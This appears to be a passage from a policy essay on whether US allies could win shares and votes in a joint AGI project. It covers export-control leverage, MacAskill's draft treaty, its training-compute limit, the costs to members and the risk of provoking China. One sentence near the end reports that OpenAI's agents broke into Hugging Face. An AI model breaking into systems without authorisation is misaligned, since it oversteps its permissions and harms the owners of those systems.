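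To prevent this, Congress is considering the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026 that would ban the sale and servicing of advanced machines to Chinese chipmakers. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they didn't, the US government would have to apply its own rules to any machine with even one American component, which includes nearly all of ASML's machines. In late November, lawmakers were discussing whether to add the bill to the annual defence bill in December.

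The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. But he also said that if the bill passed, he would ask the US administration not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with his EU colleagues. Earlier in the year, the Dutch had sent a trade delegation to lobby against the bill. The government has not said that it could stop American chip production, and it probably would have if it were confident of that.

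Earlier disputes ended in much the same way. The Dutch approved a licence to export EUV machines to China in 2018, then let it lapse in 2019 after American lobbying, before ASML had shipped any. In 2023 they also restricted some older machines. Van der Lugt says the United States brought its support for Ukraine into those negotiations. Using that support as leverage may be the most effective counter-threat, because the support has nothing to do with chips and Dutch companies cannot replace it by finding another supplier.

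### What a halt would cost the Netherlands

ASML expects sales of €44–45 billion in 2026 (Bakolia, 2026, *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*). Almost all of its customers are in Asia and the United States, and less than one percent of its 2025 revenue came from Europe. So the Dutch couldn't make up for the sales lost to an embargo by selling in Europe.

China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's business this year, or roughly €9 billion. The MATCH Act mostly threatens that share, and Dutch member of parliament Nicole Maes called the bill "disastrous" for ASML and therefore for the Dutch economy. An embargo on Taiwan and the United States would cost much more. ASML might also lose the income it needs to stay ahead of competitors, and its customers would have a strong reason to fund a rival, even one that took ten years to succeed.

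ASML would still be useful in a negotiation. Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of the think tank Bruegel argue that Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep advanced machines out of China. Casteels accepts the reasoning but thinks the Netherlands needs the United States far more. The Dutch could use ASML more safely by offering to expand production and give the joint project's suppliers priority. Chipmakers want more machines than the company can build, so this promise would be valuable to Washington immediately, and the Netherlands would earn money by keeping it. This is close to Leicht's plan for building leverage through integration, except that the Dutch would ask for votes as well as access.

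### Memory, materials, talent and markets

South Korea could put pressure on the United States faster than the Netherlands could. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips placed next to the processor, and most of it comes from two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung. Every new processor needs its own memory, so if South Korea halted exports, processor deliveries would fall as soon as memory stocks ran out. The American company Micron also makes this memory and would try to expand production, but new factories take years to build.

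Japan supplies much of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines print on. Factories use it up continuously, so a threat to withhold it would also work quickly at first. In 2019 Japan tightened export controls on photoresist and two other materials going to South Korea. Korean factories kept running, and South Korea invested in finding other sources. The restrictions probably did more to encourage competitors than to change Korean policy, so such a threat may be less effective the second time.

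Belfield names Britain and Canada as the main allied sources of AI talent, but their governments would struggle to withhold that talent. A democracy can't easily order its citizens home from well-paid jobs in California, and many would settle in America permanently if it tried.

Closing the European market would cost American AI companies a lot of revenue. It would also take the best models away from European businesses, which is the harm allies want a joint project to prevent. A narrower measure, such as barring American developers from public contracts, would be easier to sustain but would put less pressure on Washington.

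### Taiwan's place in the design

TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that the rest of the supply chain needs. If it stopped deliveries, American companies would feel the loss within months, before existing machines wore out. Belfield calls TSMC the most important company in the allied part of the chain.

MacAskill nevertheless leaves Taiwan out of the founding group because he hopes that China, which claims the island as its own territory, will join the project. Taiwan could still apply to be an ordinary member under the name Chinese Taipei. MacAskill doesn't mention that the United States doesn't formally recognise Taiwan as a state, which would also make it awkward for the two to sign a founding treaty.

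Taiwan would therefore supply the project's chips without holding part of the encrypted weights or having any say under the founders' consent rule. It would have reason to resent this, but it could hardly stop deliveries, because it depends on American support against a Chinese attack. Without Taiwan, the other allies' coalition wouldn't control the quickest way to interrupt American chip supply. Washington would deal with Taiwan separately, from the stronger position.

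### The threat of a project without America

Belfield thinks that if Washington refused to include allies, they might have "a credible alternative" in a joint project of their own. It would combine Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Even if the allied project never caught up, withholding these resources from the American project would shrink the American lead over China, and he thinks Washington would rather include the allies than accept that.

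He calls this very much a second-best option, which allies would use to get into the American project. The threat is more believable in one respect, because allies would have something to fall back on if it failed. But Europe's budgets are far too small for frontier AI, and the East Asian factories make chips that American companies design. Allies would have to replace Nvidia's designs and software as well as its money.

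Belfield himself doubts that the East Asian members could withhold what they make, because they rely on the United States for their defence against China. If Washington threatened to withdraw, they would have to arm themselves, or Britain and France would have to extend their nuclear protection to Asia, and he finds both doubtful. The same objection applies to Europe, where American support for Ukraine has already come up in talks about lithography machines. The allies with the most useful factories are therefore among those that would take the greatest military risk by withholding their products.

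MacAskill replies that the threats "might not even need to be particularly credible", because his treaty would leave the United States in control of most decisions. Suppose a halt in chip supplies would cost the United States $300 billion, and giving allies a few minor votes would cost it the equivalent of $10 billion. It should then agree if it sees more than a one in thirty chance that the allies would carry out the threat.

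But allies need more than minor votes. If they asked for a real veto over releasing models, and American officials valued their freedom to decide alone at $200 billion, the chance would have to be better than two in three. The founders' consent rule, which would let four allies block a major decision, is closer to a real veto than to a minor vote. Allies might well bargain their way into a project without getting the rule that would make membership worthwhile.

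### The American position in 2026

The US government became more involved in AI in 2026, but mostly by dealing with its own companies and with China. It treated allies mainly as customers for restricted models and as suppliers under Pax Silica, which gives nobody a vote on how companies develop AI.

In September, after President Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) says the two leaders agreed that safety measures were necessary. If the dialogue works, it could give China some of the reassurance that Belfield expects from a joint project, but allies would not take part in it.

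On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Around the same time he and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do, hire outside auditors, and set up independent committees to supervise the teams doing the checks. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary. It leaves American companies to manage AI safety with help from auditors they choose, which is very different from a government-sponsored project that foreign governments help to run.

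Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to coordinate federal work so that America keeps leading the world in the technology. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the groups it will consult, which include consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, but not foreign governments. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told AI companies in October to report incidents. A 120-day timetable would run to about February 2027, so the task force's conclusions could still change American policy.

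Allies have some hope of getting the United States to agree because the administration isn't united. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, says the task force has to reconcile fiercely divided factions in the cabinet. In October, Britain also got the White House to reverse its policy on pre-release testing, but the reversal restored something Britain had before, and Washington gave up very little.

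In the most recent step, the task force met the companies on 3 December to discuss carrying out the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January 2027. As of early December, no published American plan gave allies shares or votes in an AGI project. Trump has also said that AI development can't be slowed down, whereas MacAskill wants a joint project largely so that its members can slow down at dangerous moments.

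### What might change Washington's mind

MacAskill thinks a joint project would probably need an event that suddenly changed political opinion. If American leaders expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, he thinks sharing costs is among the better reasons to include allies. They might instead take an intelligence explosion seriously, and think, for example, that AI algorithms could become 100,000 times more efficient within a year or that the economy could start doubling annually. He expects them to accept much larger costs in that case, and to take allied threats more seriously because frightened governments do more extreme things.

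He thinks a joint project is more likely in the second case, but that the first case is more likely to happen. Forethought's Intelsat study similarly expects rising costs and security worries to draw governments in. This is all conjecture, since nobody has seen how American leaders behave when they believe an intelligence explosion is about to begin.

American officials might well become less willing to share AI. In a government test, Claude Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours, Stanciuc reported in July. A discovery like that could persuade officials that AI is too important to leave to companies and that foreigners shouldn't have it. Events in 2026 give this worry some support. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the government's main responses that autumn were a voluntary accord with American companies, a dialogue with China and a task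 force to keep America ahead.

American leaders could also change their minds too late for allies to take advantage of it. MacAskill suggests that a small group of democracies form a coalition before talks with Washington begin. European governments had two years to form one before the Intelsat agreements. If American leaders changed their minds only after an intelligence explosion had started, allies might have a few weeks to do so.

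## What allies would give up by joining

If Washington did offer a joint project, allies would have to decide whether the benefits of membership outweighed what they would give up. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, members would contribute money and limit the AI they train at home. Joining could also leave them with one supplier instead of several, and draw them into any conflict the project provoked with China.

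### The limit on training

Under the draft, published by Forethought, a member would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. The member would also have to accept oversight so that the project could check that the model wasn't learning to automate much of AI research.

The leading developers have probably passed the limit already. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or half the limit. Grok 4 already held the record in September 2025, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the largest run would have reached 10²⁷ operations in early 2026 and nearly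 four times that by December. This is an extrapolation, because companies often keep the real figures secret.

Training runs of this size will soon be routine. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so that site could reach the treaty's limit in about a week. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield thinks a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 200 times the limit, is possible by 2030.

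The project could change the limit as algorithms improved. The draft's list of major decisions does not include changing the limit or approving a member's run, so the United States could apparently decide both with its own majority. It could lower the limit, or leave it at 10²⁷ while the project's own models grew.

Staying out wouldn't give an ally much more freedom, because non-members in good standing have to respect the same limit. Only a country willing to lose its AI-related trade with members could ignore it. The United States might also impose a similar limit without a treaty. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the US government could take most of the computing power that frontier training needs by using the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders ahead of other customers'. Whether the act allows this is disputed.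 If it does, allies that refused the treaty's limit might be unable to get enough American chips to exceed it.

### Mistral and the freedom to leave

Mistral is far from the limit today. It trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral 3*. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so at 40 percent efficiency those chips would need about 26 years to reach 10²⁷ operations.

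Mistral's 44-megawatt data centre in Paris has 13,800 newer chips. If each does two and a half times the work of an H100, the site could reach the limit in a little over two years. Mistral plans to have 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027, according to The Decoder's *Mistral AI borrows 830 million dollars to operate a new data center*. With similar chips, that would cut the time to about six months. Mistral aims for up to one gigawatt by 2030, according to ServerNews' *Концепция европейского ИИ-суверенитета Mistral AI включает создание 1 ГВт мощностей* (2026), which would be enough to reach the limit in about five weeks.

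Mistral couldn't use all of this capacity for training, because it has already sold some of it in advance to companies such as ASML (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*). So the limit would probably start to restrict Mistral near the end of the decade. The company would then need permission from an organisation that had hired one of its American competitors, and would have to open its training to inspection. The test for approval would also be awkward, because customers pay for models that write software well, and writing software is a large part of AI research.

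France, Mistral's home, isn't among the proposed founders. It could join by buying shares, but it would have no part in the founders' consent rule. If France stayed outside in good standing, Mistral would face the same training limit and, worse, might be unable to buy frontier chips, because the draft promises that ability only to members. Mistral's expansion could fail for lack of chips long before it reached the 10²⁷ limit.

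The eight allied founders would lose little at first, since none of them has an independent developer known to train above the limit. The loss would grow over time because it would make leaving harder. The freedom to withdraw, which Belfield counts on to give allies influence, is only useful if an ally could manage on its own. If the frontier reached 2 × 10²⁹ by 2030, a member that had kept to the limit would never have trained a model larger than one two-hundredth of that size. If it left and tried to catch up, it would lose its good standing and therefore its access to the project's models.

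The draft has no withdrawal clause either. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally can't leave a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Allies would want an explicit right to leave. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen suggests that China could pause its frontier programme without dismantling it, and allies could do the same. An ally that kept its research team and data centres could restart its programme if the United States broke the agreement.

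### The bill

For every trillion dollars the project spent, the eight allied founders would owe $150 billion, or about $19 billion each on average. If the project spent $10 trillion, the average founder would owe nearly $190 billion. These figures are probably minimums, because the draft doesn't seem to charge for the tenth of the shares set aside for countries in good standing. The other shareholders might have to cover that part, which would raise the eight founders' total to about $167 billion per trillion.

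The draft doesn't specify how the eight countries would divide the cost. An equal split would cost New Zealand about 7 percent of its annual economic output. If the countries paid in proportion to the size of their economies, Germany would owe roughly $36 billion and New Zealand about $2 billion.

Nineteen billion dollars is about seventeen times the most Canada is putting into Cohere, and a little under a quarter of Britain's annual defence spending. Over five years, it would come to under $4 billion a year, which most of the eight could afford if their voters saw AGI as a matter of national security. Together, the eight would pay more than the €100 billion that Belfield says the European Commission was reportedly considering in 2024 for five to seven years of AI research.

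The same money would buy a lot of computing power. Mistral's Paris chips cost about $60,000 each, judging by the loan described in Laurent's *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* (2026). At that price, an average founder's share would buy about 310,000 chips, enough for the gigawatt that Mistral hopes to have by 2030. All eight shares would buy about 2.5 million chips, with the computing power of roughly 6 million H100s. That is about as much as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI together were using at the end of 2025, by the estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

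Buildings, electricity and staff would cost extra, and Nvidia couldn't deliver that many chips at once. The American companies also keep growing. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before. So $150 billion wouldn't keep allies at the frontier for long, but it would give them a lot of their own capacity for running models.

An ally could also buy access. At $20 a month, a common price for a basic paid plan, $19 billion would cover almost 80 million people for a year, more than twice the number who work in Britain. They would have AI immediately. A member of the project, by contrast, would pay for its models on top of its investment. But the subscriptions would give the ally no votes, and the United States could stop them.

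Membership would at least earn a share of the profits in proportion to investment. An average founder with just under 2 percent would recover its money at very different speeds, depending on how much the project made:

| Project's annual profit | Average founder's share | Time to recover $19 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.9 billion | 20 years |
| $200 billion | $3.75 billion | 5 years |
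| $1 trillion | $19 billion | 1 year |

Nobody can say which row is most realistic, because nobody has sold AGI before. The project's American majority could keep prices low, so that users rather than shareholders got most of the benefit. A long pause for safety would delay income, and the project might spend whatever it earned on the next training run. The terms are also interim, so an ally could lose part of its share just as the profits began.

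### Would a joint project provoke China?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, whether the United States races alone or as part of a coalition of democracies. They reason from two assumptions made by supporters of racing, that the first state with superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

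If both are true, China would have good reason to stop a Western project before it succeeded, because superintelligence might let its owner disable China's nuclear weapons. China might attack data centres or chip factories with cyber or conventional weapons and hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman think the West could avoid this risk only if China didn't understand superintelligence, didn't know how far the project had got, or expected to win. But a China that didn't understand superintelligence wouldn't be racing, and a project this large would be hard to hide. If China expected to win, the race would be so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety. Better security wouldn't solve the problem either, because China would keep up if it could steal the models and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

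Joining would expose allies in particular to the risk of attack, because MacAskill would put half of the project's computing power on their territory. A Chinese government that wanted to avoid bombing the United States might bomb a data centre in Japan or South Korea instead.

China could join the project, but it would have to stop training its largest models while Americans ran everything. Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to stop, because China might expect the United States to keep control of the technology and break its promises later.

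Katzke and Futerman would prefer a treaty that included China and banned anyone from developing superintelligence. It wouldn't cover AI in general, because military and civilian uses are too hard to separate. Governments would watch for very large data centres by satellite and use auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips to check what happened inside. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a "trust dilemma", in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does.

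In their example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A government should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in nine, so inspections wouldn't have to be perfect. But this result depends on the lone racer gaining little. If racing alone were worth 9 points, the government would need a better than even chance, and if it were worth more than 10, the government would race whatever its rival did. American officials who think they could win safely would therefore reject the model, and better inspections wouldn't change their minds.

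Inspectors would probably find it harder to distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI than Katzke and Futerman expect. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. In satellite images, a data centre that serves customers may look just like one that trains the next model. Under a working treaty, nobody would build AGI, so allies would not be left behind by an American one, but they would also go without its benefits.

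Belfield and MacAskill reply that an allied project would have a larger lead and so could slow down. A project twelve months ahead of China could spend six months on safety and still finish first, while one three months ahead couldn't. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts this reasoning but questions whether the lead would grow as planned, since China might merge its own developers, try harder to steal models, or blockade Taiwan. Pausing might also be politically hard if governments had set up the project to beat China. Allies could reduce this political difficulty by agreeing on the pauses in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes checkpoints that a project can't pass without evidence that the next stage is safe, and a board with legal power to refuse new training runs.

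Katzke and Futerman assume that China would see the danger in time and act, and that inspections could reassure it. The reply assumes that China couldn't close the gap, and that the project would really use its lead to slow down. In mid-2025, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) took the view that a race to AGI hadn't begun, despite all the talk of one. If that is still true, a large allied project might start one.

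### One supplier instead of several

Allies now have some choice between American companies. While the EU agency ENISA was waiting for Anthropic's Mythos in 2026, it could turn to OpenAI. If there had been only one project, ENISA would have had no alternative.

The 2024 Forethought note guesses that a single Western project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, though it stresses how uncertain this is. Competing companies have a reason to sell better models sooner, to more people and for less money. They also have the expertise to expose one another's misconduct. If somebody secretly trained the only leading model to obey one politician, fewer outsiders could find out. Because there is only one president, a single project would probably also work more closely with the White House than several companies could.

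MacAskill's draft relies on several governments to check one another. That might work fairly well against a coup, but allies' votes can't easily replace price competition, because the draft treats pricing as an ordinary decision.

Europe could lose legal power as well. The EU can currently fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, and the draft doesn't specify whether the project would. If the project had immunity, the EU, which wouldn't be a founding member, would have much less power over frontier AI.

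Forethought suggests, as a partial remedy, that the project train and test the basic models and that several companies adapt and sell them. This would restore some competition, though every product would depend on the project's models. It also warns that the project could drop such rules more easily than a company can escape real competitors.

Another option in the same note is to keep several developers and limit how far ahead the leader can get. The leader would have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. If compute grows fivefold a year, those models would be about 17 months behind the best one. The actual gap would be shorter, because effective compute also counts better algorithms. If Mistral and Cohere could buy those weights, allies would have a strong fallback and several suppliers. But the United States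 would have to impose the rule on its own companies.

Forethought doubts the claim, which some people use to argue for a joint project, that AI development will end up in one place anyway. If AGI earned $2.5 trillion and cost $1 trillion to train, two developers could split the income and both make money. But even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided warning about concentrated power, acknowledges a case for having fewer developers, since many competitors may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

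### The countries outside

The nine founders have about 760 million people between them, less than a tenth of the world's population. MacAskill himself calls the group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". He defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get some international control over AGI, because a small group can agree faster and the United States wouldn't accept China as a founder. He thinks the alternative, one country making all the decisions, would be worse.

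Besides access and trade, countries that stay outside the project in good standing would get promises that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also get a "fair share of newly-valuable resources", a phrase the draft doesn't define.

The tenth of the equity set aside for countries outside the founding group would be worth little per person. Half of it would be divided equally among countries and half according to population. If every country outside the founding group qualified, India would have about 1 percent of the total equity. On an annual profit of $200 billion, India's share would be $2 billion, or around $1.40 for each Indian. The American share would be worth about $300 for each American, although the United States, unlike India, would have paid for its share.

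The promises about sovereignty may matter more to outsiders, but they would be hard to enforce. Justen points out that a country far enough ahead in AI could break its agreements with few consequences, and that others might expect this and refuse to make a deal. Their refusal would be a danger for members too. In its note on world government, Forethought expects that countries afraid of domination may steal models, neglect safety to catch up, or attack.

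The division would be especially awkward in Europe, where Germany and the Netherlands would be founders and France, Italy and Poland would not. If France let Mistral exceed the training limit without permission, the treaty would require Germany and the Netherlands to stop AI-related trade with France, a barrier that the EU's single market rules forbid between members. The draft invites the EU to join as a whole, which might prevent this conflict, but the other 25 member states would then have to accept the training limit without a founding vote to change it.
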